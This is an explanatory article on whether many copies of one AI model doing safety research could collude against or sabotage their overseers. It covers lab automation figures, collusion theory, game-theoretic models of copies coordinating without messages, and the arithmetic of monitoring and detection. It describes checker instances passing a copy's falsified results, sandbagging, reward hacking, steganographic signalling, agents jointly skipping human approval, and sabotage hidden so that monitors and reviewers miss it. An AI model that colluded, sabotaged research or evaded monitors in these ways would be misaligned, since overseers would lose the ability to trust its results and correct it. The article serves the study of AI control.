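# Collusion and sabotage among many AI instances doing safety research

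## Why many copies of one model may do safety research, and what could go wrong

AI safety research involves finding out whether an AI model behaves as its makers intend, and changing the model when it does not. Companies that build large models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, now give a growing part of their research to the models themselves, including some safety research. A company can run as many copies of a trained model as its computers allow, so many identical copies can do this research at once. Nobody can yet show that such a model is trustworthy. The copies might act together against the people who oversee them, and they might sabotage safety research without anyone noticing.

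An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and context (the text it works from). An agent is an instance that uses tools, such as a code editor, and acts over many steps. Copying a model costs far less than training one, so a developer can spread the high cost of training over millions of instances, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025).

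Some safety research concerns training methods. For example, a team might try a new way of rewarding a model and check whether the model then lies less. Other research develops evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. A company may base its decision to release a model on the results. Researchers also run experiments closer to natural science, looking inside a network or putting a model in odd situations to learn why it acts as it does. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) adds conceptual questions that do not come up when the goal is simply a stronger model, such as what it means for a system to be aligned.

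One reason to give safety research to models is speed. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI argues that automated research could help it solve alignment, and that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. Its 2023 Superalignment plan had already called for a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, to run on vast amounts of computing power. Anthropic has since set agents to propose and test ideas on an open alignment problem.

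Safety research may also fall behind capabilities research. OpenAI concedes that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace, and the gap will presumably widen if models speed up only the development of stronger models. Lermen expects it to widen even if models also do safety work, because an automated researcher can work to raise a coding benchmark score, which a model cannot fake, while nobody has a comparable measure of non-deception. The risk of a growing gap is a reason to use models for safety work, but the lack of a clear measure makes doing so risky, because people have trouble telling good work from bad without one.

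### How much of the research models already do

Most public numbers come from the AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes to track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The most widely reported figure was that Anthropic's model, Claude, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

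"Leads" has a technical meaning, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. Anthropic used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 a model "collaborates": it does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work stood at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5. The company worked all this out from its own records, Slack messages included, and calls the index a prototype, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

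In the same month, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That figure covers AI research in general. The closest figure for safety alone is a share of computing power. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the AI-driven part. The number of safety agents can't be calculated from these shares, because one large training run can use more computing power than many agents reading documents. Anthropic also cautions that safety research can take a lot of time and little computing power.

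On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour; before June, total agent running time had still been below human working time. Over the preceding six months, though, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary, and like Anthropic's, they cover all AI research. The two companies' figures are hard to compare because Anthropic counted agents at one moment, while OpenAI reported a ratio of working hours.

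In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided an outside check on one of the two companies. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure describes one person's output and the 1.9 describes a whole company's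 progress, but the gap between them is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers gain something by being able to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, but they can't check the reasoning themselves. So the rough scale of automated research is fairly clear, but how much of it is safety research is mostly a guess.

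### Telling collusion and sabotage from their neighbours

Researchers call a model untrusted when it is capable enough to do harm and nobody has established that its intentions are good. The term doesn't imply that its intentions are bad. "Intention" and "aim" here mean a stable pattern in what a model works towards, whether or not it has any inner life. Oversight is everything people do, directly or through other models, to see and correct what agents do. Much of it relies on transcripts, which record an agent's actions and, where the company keeps it, its written reasoning.

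Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of agents by the agents' goals and by what people want from them. Agents may fail to cooperate when they share a goal (miscoordination) or when their goals differ (conflict). Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when firms that should compete fix a price. In research, the equivalent is agents cooperating against the interests or rules of those they work for.

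Instances collude when, for example, one reports a result that its own logs contradict, and a second, assigned to check the first, notices the contradiction and passes the result anyway. This is the obvious weak point of untrusted monitoring, the practice of using one untrusted instance to check the work of another. Collusion takes much the same skill as the teamwork a company asks for, such as twenty instances dividing up an evaluation and keeping a shared list of dead ends. A company that trains agents to work well together therefore probably can't avoid training some of the ability to collude.

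A broad definition of collusion seems more useful than the one some people prefer, which covers only secret agreements, because agents might break rules together without bothering to hide it. This possibility became a practical concern when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Secrecy matters more for detecting collusion than for defining it. Hidden signalling, or steganography, means passing a message inside innocent-looking content so that an observer does not notice the message exists.

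Instances can also go wrong together without cooperating, because their errors share a cause. This is called correlated failure, and from the outside it can look a lot like collusion. For example, if training has left a model with a mistaken idea of how a statistical test works, a thousand instances running separate experiments will all make the same mistake.

A single agent can commit sabotage, which means deliberately making work worse, or its conclusions wrong, while appearing to do it properly. Suppose an experiment on whether a new training method makes a model less deceptive gives the wrong answer. If the agent that ran the comparison accidentally loaded the wrong version of the model, it made an honest error. If it discovered that the scoring program rewards a stock phrase and trained the model to produce that phrase, it cheated. Cheating, or reward hacking, is getting a good score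 in a way the task's designers did not intend, and a cheating agent may have no interest in what the company concludes. If the agent picked test questions to hide the method's benefit and reported the result as a fair trial, leading the company to drop a method that works, it committed sabotage.

A model sandbags when it deliberately performs below its ability, typically on a test of the model itself. For example, a company might ask a model to find the flaws in a piece of code, and the model might report fewer than it could find so that the company underrates its ability. Sandbagging can also be sabotage, as when a model does worse safety research than it could in order to slow the research down.

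In all these cases, a supervisor may see the same wrong number in a table of results. Whether it is an accident, a shortcut or a deliberate deception depends on why the agent produced it, and the supervisor may not be able to determine that from a transcript.

Instructing a model to sabotage a task tests its ability to do so. Its propensity is what it tends to do when free to choose, and a model can be very good at something it never does unasked. Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on how rare the bad cases are, so a detector with a high score can still produce mostly false alarms. If only one transcript in a million is bad, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the good ones produces about 10,000 false alarms for that single bad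 transcript.

### Four conditions for the feared outcome

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a post about tracking the effects of such automation, lists sabotage of alignment experiments among the ways people could lose oversight of research. For many instances to do this together, and for it to matter, four things would have to be true at once:

1. The instances share an aim contrary to their overseers' aims.
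2. They can coordinate.
3. The damage goes unnoticed.
4. The damage changes a decision that matters.

The list organizes the evidence and does not come from the literature. It deliberately excludes some harms, such as damage by a lone saboteur, which does not require the second condition, and correlated honest errors, which can ruin a body of research without the first.

Copies of one model share their training, so a shared aim is more plausible among them than among unrelated models, though a model's aims may also vary with its task and instructions. The copies might coordinate through messages or shared files. They might also coordinate without any contact, if they reason alike and separately arrive at the same plan.

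On the third condition, the Anthropic figures give some idea of how monitoring is divided between machines and people. An automated monitor checks every agent action on the company's main platform, usually within seconds, before the action takes effect. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reach a human, Mint reports. Whether damage goes unnoticed therefore depends mostly on other models.

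People probably couldn't take over much of that reading. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day, roughly ten thousand times the 100 million words that 1,000 full-time researchers could read. The estimate is generous because it assumes that the agents are almost never idle, but even agents that wrote a hundredth as much would produce roughly a hundred times what the researchers could read.

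The fourth condition deserves more attention than it gets. Spoiling most experiments would achieve nothing because their results change nothing. But a false result could do harm if it came from the evaluation just before a release, or if it led a company to train its next model with a worse method. OpenAI stresses that people still judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. This is a safeguard, but it is weaker if agents produced the results that people are judging.

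Because all four conditions must hold, one might multiply four probabilities and feel reassured. Give each an even chance, purely for illustration, and the product is one in sixteen, about 6%. The multiplication is valid only if each factor is the probability of that condition given the ones before it:

P(outcome) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

and the conditions are unlikely to be independent. The training that gave the instances a common aim could also help them coordinate. If the monitor is another instance of the same model, it could make the damage easier to hide as well. Keep the first probability at one half, raise each of the others to 0.9, and the product is about 36%. Neither number estimates anything. The point is that evidence on one condition can shift the others, and that firm evidence against any single one would bring the whole product down.

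No published study seems to combine many instances, real safety research and covert intent in one experiment. Researchers would need a model with a known hidden aim, many copies of it, and research questions whose answers they already knew, and answering such questions is hardly research. The available evidence gives up some of these elements to get others. In a theoretical argument, researchers can assume a hidden aim and work out what follows, but real models may not resemble the assumption. In a controlled experiment, they can plant the aim or ask for sabotage, but they usually use a few instances and a small task, and the result is much better evidence of what models can do than of what they tend to do. Case reports cover real work with realistic numbers of agents, but someone has to infer the motives afterwards. Outside assessors can see internal data that other outsiders can't, but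 the company may then redact the most important parts, as happened to METR.

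## Theory: whether copies of one model would act together

Hammond and colleagues classify collusion as a problem of competitive settings, such as markets. A research group seems cooperative, since a company wants its agents to share data and divide up the work, but the company deliberately sets them against each other when it has one look for mistakes in another's work. Hammond and colleagues list collusion in such adversarial safety schemes among the problems that groups of agents pose for AI safety. A company might therefore want two copies to cooperate while they write an evaluation, but not while one of them checks it.

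Hammond and colleagues separate collusion, miscoordination and conflict, which depend on the agents' incentives, from seven risk factors that mostly don't depend on them. The factors include gaps in what each agent knows, how the agents are connected, and whether they can trust one another's promises. They put correlated failures among similar agents under network effects, and goals that a group has but its members lack under emergent agency. Agents that can't make credible promises to each other miss out on mutual gains. This is a problem when people want the agents to cooperate, but it also makes unwanted cooperation harder.

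Most of the theory about AI collusion concerns very capable systems in general. Copies of a single model come up mainly as an exception.

### Drexler's case that designers can prevent collusion

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues against the belief that several very capable AI systems would inevitably collude against people, which would make it pointless to use one to check another. He repeats the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, with added comments from 2025. He focuses on "oracles", which answer questions and do not act in the world. He allows that an oracle might give deceptive answers to pursue a goal of its own, and asks what would stop a group of them from supporting one another's deceptions.

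Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and their opposites, which make it harder. The last column of the table applies them to many copies of one model doing research, a case he was not writing about.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Copies of one model doing research |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Many |
| Partial collusion is enough | A single defector can ruin it | Depends on how many instances check each result |
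| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Same training, though tasks and instructions differ |
| Free communication | Few, narrow channels | Often shared files and messages |
| Repeated decisions, visible actions | Single decisions, little visibility | Long tasks, with some work visible to other agents |
| Common knowledge of all this | Little shared knowledge of the strategic situation | Much background knowledge in common |

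He argues in part that a sensible designer would choose the middle column anyway. A company that wants good answers will ask several different systems to propose them and others to criticise them, and any one critic can expose a deception. Limiting the connections between systems avoids unwanted dependencies, and each system needs only the information for its own task. The company can also give a fixed model one problem after another without letting it remember the earlier ones, so that it can't return a favour or punish a betrayal. This works for an oracle that answers separate questions, but it suits research agents badly, because an agent running a long series of experiments needs notes, and other instances may read them.

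The standard objection is that designers can't outthink systems much smarter than they are. Suppose that twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, but the designer has arranged the rewards so that each has reason to expose the rest. The objector expects the systems to find a way around this that the designer didn't foresee. Their method could be simple. Each system could estimate how the others are likely to reason, and cooperate if it expects enough cooperation in return. The systems don't need to share the same goals, because unless their goals are exact opposites, some bargain will usually leave each of them better off than a fight would. People would be left out of the bargain because they can't predict the systems well enough to join it.

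Drexler replies that he is claiming only that some arrangements of capable systems resist collusion, and that to refute this a critic must show that every arrangement fails. This seems right, but it doesn't help a company much, because a company needs to know how likely its own arrangement is to fail. The objection is also limited, because it concerns systems far beyond human ability, and its proponents can accept that weaker systems might fail to cooperate. Neither argument settles how present models would behave.

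Drexler concedes that copies give identical answers to identical questions, including deceptive answers, though this is collusion only in a trivial sense. He also concedes that they might give different but mutually supporting deceptive answers to different questions. He proposes treating a set of copies, for some purposes, as a single source of information, so that agreement among ten of them counts for little more than one opinion. He still thinks some restrictions work on copies. Without a channel between them, they can't coordinate on anything that one has learned and the others haven't, and without a shared clock they will struggle to time their actions together. An overseer could also restart a copy from a saved state and vary its situation many times, which makes some deceptions unwise. Drexler would use systems that are not copies for many pairs of roles, such as author and critic.

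### Why numbers break up cartels but might not break up copies

Drexler's claim that larger numbers can make collusion harder has a precise counterpart in the economics of cartels. Suppose n identical firms share a market and tacitly agree to charge the monopoly price. Together they earn a profit of Π each period, so each firm earns Π/n. A firm that slightly undercuts the others captures the whole market and earns almost Π, but only for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost permanently, so no firm earns a profit again.

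How much this threat matters to a firm depends on its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Keeping to the agreement is worth

Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (Π/n) / (1 − δ)

and undercutting is worth Π. The cartel can last only if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

To sustain collusion, two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, ten firms need 0.9, and a thousand need 0.999. With a thousand firms, one that undercuts the others earns as much in a single period as it would in a thousand periods of collusion, so only an extremely patient firm would keep colluding.

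The calculation assumes that everyone notices the price cut at once. George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treats detection as the central problem for a cartel. A firm can give secret discounts, and its rivals may see only that they have lost some customers, which also happens by chance. If a price cut goes unnoticed for k periods, the requirement rises to δ ≥ (1 − 1/n)^(1/k). For ten firms and a delay of five periods, that is about 0.98 instead of 0.9. Stigler pointed out that a government helps colluding suppliers when it opens sealed bids in public, because they can see who undercut the agreed price. Shared logs that help people follow a group of agents might also help the agents monitor each other.

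All of this depends on rivalry. Undercutting tempts a firm because it keeps the extra profit and doesn't care what the others lose. Suppose instead that each member values a unit of another member's profit at α times a unit of its own, where α is 0 for pure rivals and 1 for members who care only about the total. The same steps then give

δ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − 1/n)

When α is 1, the requirement disappears. Even a member that cares nothing about the future has no reason to break the agreement, because undercutting only moves profit from one member to another. When α is 0.5, a thousand members need a discount factor of just under 0.5, about what two rival firms need, so a half-shared goal cancels most of the effect of group size.

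Copies of a model may not share a goal in this sense. Identical instances can be rivals if each one's goal refers to itself. Suppose training produces a model whose goal is to get a high score on its current task. A worker and its checker then each pursue their own score, and the checker will expose the worker if doing so raises the checker's score. Each instance also stops when its task ends, so it has little future benefit to lose by breaking a tacit agreement, and such an agreement among many instances would probably collapse. Now suppose training produces a model whose goal is for its successors to keep a certain trait. Every instance then aims for the same outcome, α is close to 1, and adding more instances does not create conflict among them.

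Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that a shared goal is dangerous even if it appears only in some contexts, because whatever triggers it in one instance is likely to trigger it in others. The goal might spread from agent to agent, or many agents might meet the same trigger in a place they all use, such as a company's code repository. If so, evidence that a model has no persistent hidden goal is less reassuring than it seems. Anderson considers such failures less risky than coordinated scheming, but thinks that AI companies and outside assessors underestimate them.

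Anderson also expects groups of misbehaving agents to have more ambitious goals than their members started with. Agents with ambitious goals have more reason to recruit others, since an agent can often achieve a modest goal alone. This is plausible, though Anderson finds the evidence so far mixed.

### What replaces a bribe

Collusion in safety research might need only two instances, one that does the work and one that checks it. Jean Tirole's economic model in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) also fits this case. In it, a principal employs an agent to do a job and a supervisor to watch the agent. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the principal could not obtain herself. He can hide this evidence but can't forge it, so when he reports that he found nothing, the principal does not know whether to believe him. If the evidence would hurt the agent, the agent can pay the supervisor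 to hide it.

Let S be the amount that the agent would lose if the evidence came out, and w the supervisor's reward for producing it. The agent will pay anything up to S. Secret payments are awkward to make, so suppose that only a fraction k of the money's value reaches the supervisor. He then reports honestly only if

w > kS

If the evidence would cost the agent 100 and k is 0.6, the principal has to offer more than 60. She could also make secret payments harder or reduce what the agent has at stake, perhaps by tying less of his pay to results, but these measures have drawbacks too.

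Instances of one model have no money to offer each other, but a shared goal makes bribery unnecessary. If the supervising instance values the agent's success at α times its own, silence is worth αS to it even without a bribe, and it reports honestly only if w > αS. When α is 1, this is the same requirement as for a human supervisor who can take bribes with no loss in the transfer. Collusion through a shared goal is also harder to investigate than bribery, because there is no payment to trace and no offer for the supervisor to report.

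Instances that do not share a goal could still collude by exchanging favours. A checker might pass a copy's bad work because it expects a copy to do the same for its own work later. This is a weaker basis for collusion than a shared goal, because the instances must either remember who did what or believe that copies tend to follow the same policy.

It is unclear what the reward, w, could be for a model. A human supervisor can spend a bonus, but a running instance receives nothing it can keep, and if its goal concerns the world beyond its task, it may put no value on a high score. In that case w is zero and no reward will induce an honest report. A company can reward honest reports during training, but this works by changing the model, and if the workers and checkers are copies, it changes both. The training might make the model more honest in general, or teach it to report only the problems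 a person would have found anyway.

The more direct remedy is to find a supervisor with a low α. Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the one it watches, ideally from a different family (a separately developed line of models). He notes that companies usually use a different model, but rarely one from another family. A different model from the same company may share much of the worker's training data, so α may not be zero.

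### Matching choices without a message

Copies of a model might be able to act together without communicating. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both walk to the main clock, because each expects the other to think of it. An instance can predict a copy's choice better than that, by working out what it would do in the copy's place. Suppose one instance skews an analysis so that the company will leave the model's training unchanged, and a second instance checks the analysis. If both prefer that outcome, the checker may recognise the error as one it would have made for the same reason, and let it pass.

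Misbehaving alone is risky, so each instance has to judge how likely the other is to go along. Let success together be worth G, let acting alone and getting caught cost L, and let honest work be worth zero. If p is the probability that the other instance makes the matching choice, acting is worthwhile only if pG > (1 − p)L, or

p > L / (G + L)

If getting caught is nine times as bad as success is good, an instance has reason to collude only if p, the probability that its copy will join in, is above 0.9. Two strangers could hardly be that sure of each other, but an instance can treat its own reasoning as evidence of how its copy will reason.

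The same reasoning could lead even selfish copies to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if both stay loyal. Suppose each gets 3 if both stay loyal and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets 0. A player who believes with probability p that its copy will choose as it does expects 3p from loyalty and p + 5(1 − p) from betrayal, so loyalty is better if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. One player's choice does not cause the other's, so on one view the player should take the copy's choice as fixed and betray it. How a model would reason is a separate question, and it isn't clear that anyone knows how to train a model to treat its copies as strangers.

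In practice, p may be low. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies that read the same text have the same probability of making a given choice but may still choose differently. If a model would take a given opportunity to misbehave one time in a hundred, and the random draws are independent, two copies will both take it one time in ten thousand. An instance that estimated p from these odds would get 0.01, far below the 0.9 in the example. The more instances a plan needs, the less likely it is that all of them will act.

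Copies also work in different contexts. An agent that has spent days on an experiment may see an opportunity in something that its checker, which has read only the final report, takes for a typing error. The agent also can't be sure whether its checker is a person, another model, or a copy whose instructions change its behavior, or whether the whole situation is a test. These doubts matter less for a simple habit, such as overlooking a certain kind of mistake, than for a plan with several steps in a fixed order. Copies could share the habit without thinking of one another, while the plan would probably require the kind of channel or clock that Drexler wants to withhold.

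### Agents that would wait alone but not together

Copies could also escape human control without having a hidden goal or meaning to cooperate. A corrigible agent is willing to let people oversee it, change it or shut it down. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of agents may not be corrigible even if each member would be corrigible on its own.

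They built on a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in 2017. An agent can act, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. The action is worth some amount, u, to both the agent and the person, but only the person knows how much. If the person never makes mistakes, the agent loses nothing by waiting, since the person will approve a good action and block a bad one. Agrawal and colleagues assume a person who does make mistakes and approves the action with probability

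e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where β measures how error-prone the person is. When β is 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time. As β falls towards zero, the mistakes disappear.

Suppose that the agent's beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues show that it is willing to wait exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

An agent waits if it is unsure enough whether an action is good and trusts the person's judgment enough. If it is confident that the action is good, it goes ahead, because waiting only gives the person a chance to block it by mistake.

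With two agents, each one's best choice may depend on what the other does. Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when the other agent is off. They define group corrigibility using Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where neither agent could do better by changing only its own. The group is corrigible if both agents waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent finds waiting at least as good as its alternatives.

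In their main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with σ and β both equal to 1. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times campaign 1's value plus 0.6 times campaign 2's. The table lists agent 1's expected payoff first, then agent 2's.

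| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48). But if both are waiting, agent 1 does slightly better by acting, because the manager might mistakenly run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 2 then does better by acting too. In the only equilibrium where neither agent chooses at random, both act, although both expect less from this than from waiting together.

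The result doesn't depend on the example's narrow margin of 0.01. Agrawal and colleagues show that when one agent acts, the other should apply the rule for waiting to the difference its own action would make. By this rule, it is an equilibrium for both agents to act whenever the expected gain and loss are above 0.3, although an agent on its own would wait at any value up to 0.5. Better oversight can remove this equilibrium. If β falls to 0.5, so that the manager approves an action worth 1 about 88% of the time, agent 2 prefers to wait even when agent 1 acts.

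The advertising agents disagree about whose campaign is good, and copies of one model may not disagree in this way. But Agrawal and colleagues give another example that requires no disagreement. Suppose that the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, as might happen with two experiments whose results help explain each other. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action would wait for approval if it were alone, since 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If the other agent is going ahead, the action adds 0.55, so the agent goes ahead too. Two copies with the same beliefs and interests could therefore both skip approval, each because the other does. This can't happen when the values simply add up, and in that case any number of corrigible agents make a corrigible group.

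In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave an example in which two rival countries' AI systems respond to a cyber threat. Each system gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. If a system believes the other will act with probability q, it expects 4 − q from acting and 6 − 4q from waiting, so it acts when q is above two thirds. Both systems would prefer that both wait, but each has to trust the other to wait.

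The mathematical results rest on strong assumptions. The main analysis has two agents and one overseer. The agents choose simultaneously, can't communicate, have fixed beliefs, and know each other's beliefs. Everyone receives the same actual payoff. Agrawal and colleagues note that communication could help agents agree to wait, or could make matters worse. They report the same failure for many ways of combining the two actions' values, although the published plots of failing groups cover only one. Their result is an existence claim, like Drexler's, and doesn't show how often real groups would behave this way.

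None of this is collusion as Hammond and colleagues define it. The advertising agents have no agreement and reach an outcome that both expect to be worse than waiting, which is closer to miscoordination. A monitor that looks for conspiracies could miss it, and so could a test of each agent alone, because each would pass. Anderson notes that the reports companies publish with new models contain hardly any tests of agents in groups.

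## Theory: how the number of instances changes the odds

A company that goes from a thousand research instances to thirty thousand has more instances that could misbehave, more that could notice and report misbehavior, and more transcripts to read. The combined effect depends mostly on whether the instances behave independently or their behavior has a common cause. Nobody has measured most of the probabilities involved, so the values in the examples are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

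### One bad instance or all of them

Suppose that each instance misbehaves with probability p, whatever the others do. All N instances then behave well with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one misbehaves is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each instance misbehaves independently with probability p = 0.001, the chance that at least one misbehaves is about 10% for a hundred instances and 63% for a thousand. For 30,000, about as many as Anthropic had running at once, it is practically 100%, and on average 30 of them misbehave.

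This can happen even if every instance means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want the common good and can each take an important step alone. If each member relies on her own judgement, the group takes the step more often than it should, because it happens if even one member wrongly thinks it is a good idea. A research instance is in much the same position as that member if it skips a safety check that it wrongly thinks is pointless.

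Now suppose that instances misbehave only because of a single shared cause, such as a flaw in the model's training. The flaw has a 1% chance of existing, and if it exists, it makes every instance misbehave. The chance of any misbehaviour is then 1% whether the company runs one instance or 30,000. An instance picked at random is ten times as likely to misbehave as in the first example, but the chance of any misbehaviour among a thousand instances is 1% instead of 63%.

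Collusion depends more on whether particular instances misbehave together. The probability that a worker and its checker both misbehave is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, if they are independent, but one in a hundred if they share the flaw.

Testing a single instance before deployment could reveal a flaw that affects every instance, unless the model behaves differently when tested. But if one instance in a thousand misbehaves, a test of a thousand will find nothing 37% of the time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a small test. The method is to estimate how likely each query in a small set is to produce a harmful answer, see how the highest of these probabilities grow as the set gets larger, and extrapolate. In the paper's experiments, 86% of the misuse forecasts made from 900 samples were within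 a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000. Such forecasts are useful but rough, so a company that expects 30 bad instances might have anything from 3 to 300. Misbehaviour by research agents may also follow a different pattern from harmful answers to users.

### Whether anyone reports it

More instances can also mean more witnesses. If a thousand instances notice some wrongdoing and each independently reports it with probability 0.005, the chance that they all stay silent is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%.

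David Robert Grimes applied similar reasoning to people in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. His model, also used in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, gives each conspirator a small, independent chance of exposing the secret in any period. He concluded that a conspiracy of a few thousand people would fail within decades, and one of hundreds of thousands within five years. Independence is a reasonable approximation for people with different friends, jobs and consciences, but much less so for copies of one model.

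Suppose instead that there is an 80% chance that training has left the model unwilling to report in any circumstances, and a 20% chance that each instance reports with probability 0.005, as before. A thousand instances now all stay silent with probability

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.007 ≈ 80.1%

For 30,000 instances, the figure is 80.0%, so 29,000 extra witnesses are worth a tenth of a percentage point.

Even if instances report independently, only those that see the evidence can report it. If each has a 0.005 chance of reporting, twenty instances that see the evidence will all stay silent about 90% of the time, and a worker and its checker will both stay silent 99% of the time. The true reporting rate could be well above 0.005, since research agents have sometimes reported cheating, but when there are many instances, the odds that at least one reports depend mainly on how much of the tendency to report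 is shared across copies.

### What human reviewers would catch

If no instance reports a problem, people have to find it in the transcripts. Suppose a company's staff can read 500 transcripts a day, chosen at random, and a reader recognises a bad transcript half the time. If the instances produce 1,000 transcripts a day, the staff read half of them and have a 25% chance of catching a single bad one. If they produce 30,000, the staff read 1.7% and have a 0.8% chance. At that volume, if one bad transcript appeared every day, the staff would need about 83 days to have an even chance of catching at least one.

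If 100 of the 30,000 transcripts are bad, the chance of catching at least one rises to 57%. Widespread sabotage is therefore easier to discover, but the staff still miss most individual acts, catching fewer than one of the hundred on average. Even one catch may be valuable, because reviewers can use it to decide what to search for in the rest. But random reading is unlikely to catch a saboteur that needs to spoil only one important experiment.

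The company can respond by reading the most important transcripts first. If 300 of the 30,000 transcripts contribute to a decision to release a model, the staff can read all 300, which raises the chance of catching a bad one among them from 0.8% to 50%. To do this, the staff need to know in advance which experiments will matter, which is easier for a release test than for an early result that later work builds on.

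The 57% figure also assumes that a reviewer who is fooled by one bad transcript may still recognise the next. Copies of one model might all hide their sabotage in the same way, so that reviewers recognise either every case they read or none. If these two outcomes are equally likely, the probability of discovering any of the 100 bad transcripts falls to about 41%. With a thousand bad transcripts it is 50%, compared with almost 100% if each is recognised or missed independently. More sabotage can't raise it further, because there is a 50% chance that reviewers would recognise none of it.

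### Why rare sabotage produces mostly false alarms

Reviewers would do better if an automated detector chose transcripts for them. Suppose the detector flags 80% of sabotaged transcripts and 1% of innocent ones. If 30 of the 30,000 transcripts contain sabotage, it flags 24 of those and about 300 innocent ones, so only about 7% of the transcripts it flags contain sabotage. The table varies these assumptions.

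| Sabotaged transcripts in 30,000 | False-alarm rate | Sabotaged ones flagged | Innocent ones flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 24 | 300 | 7% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 300 | 0.8% |
| 30 | 5% | 24 | 1,500 | 1.6% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 24 | 30 | 44% |

The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the share of sabotage the detector catches. In the first row, even if the detector caught all 30 cases, only 9% of its alarms would be correct.

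A detector can be well worth having even if most of its alarms are false. In the first row, the staff can read every flagged transcript and have a 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, chance of catching each act of sabotage, compared with 0.8% for random reading. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, they can read only a third of the alarms, and the chance drops to 13%. These figures assume that people read as carefully after 300 false alarms as they did at the start, which seems optimistic.

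Security specialists have long known about this problem. The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002) illustrates it with a lie detector used to look for 10 spies among 10,000 employees. In computer security, Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that detecting intrusions requires a very low false-alarm rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most newer methods based on machine learning still raised false alarms about 1% of the time, and only a rare exception reached 0.1%. These rates are for detecting intruders in computer systems and may not apply to detectors that read transcripts.

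Checking every action separately makes false alarms more common. If a detector wrongly flags each harmless action with 1% probability, independently of the others, a transcript of 100 harmless actions has a 63% chance of at least one flag.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

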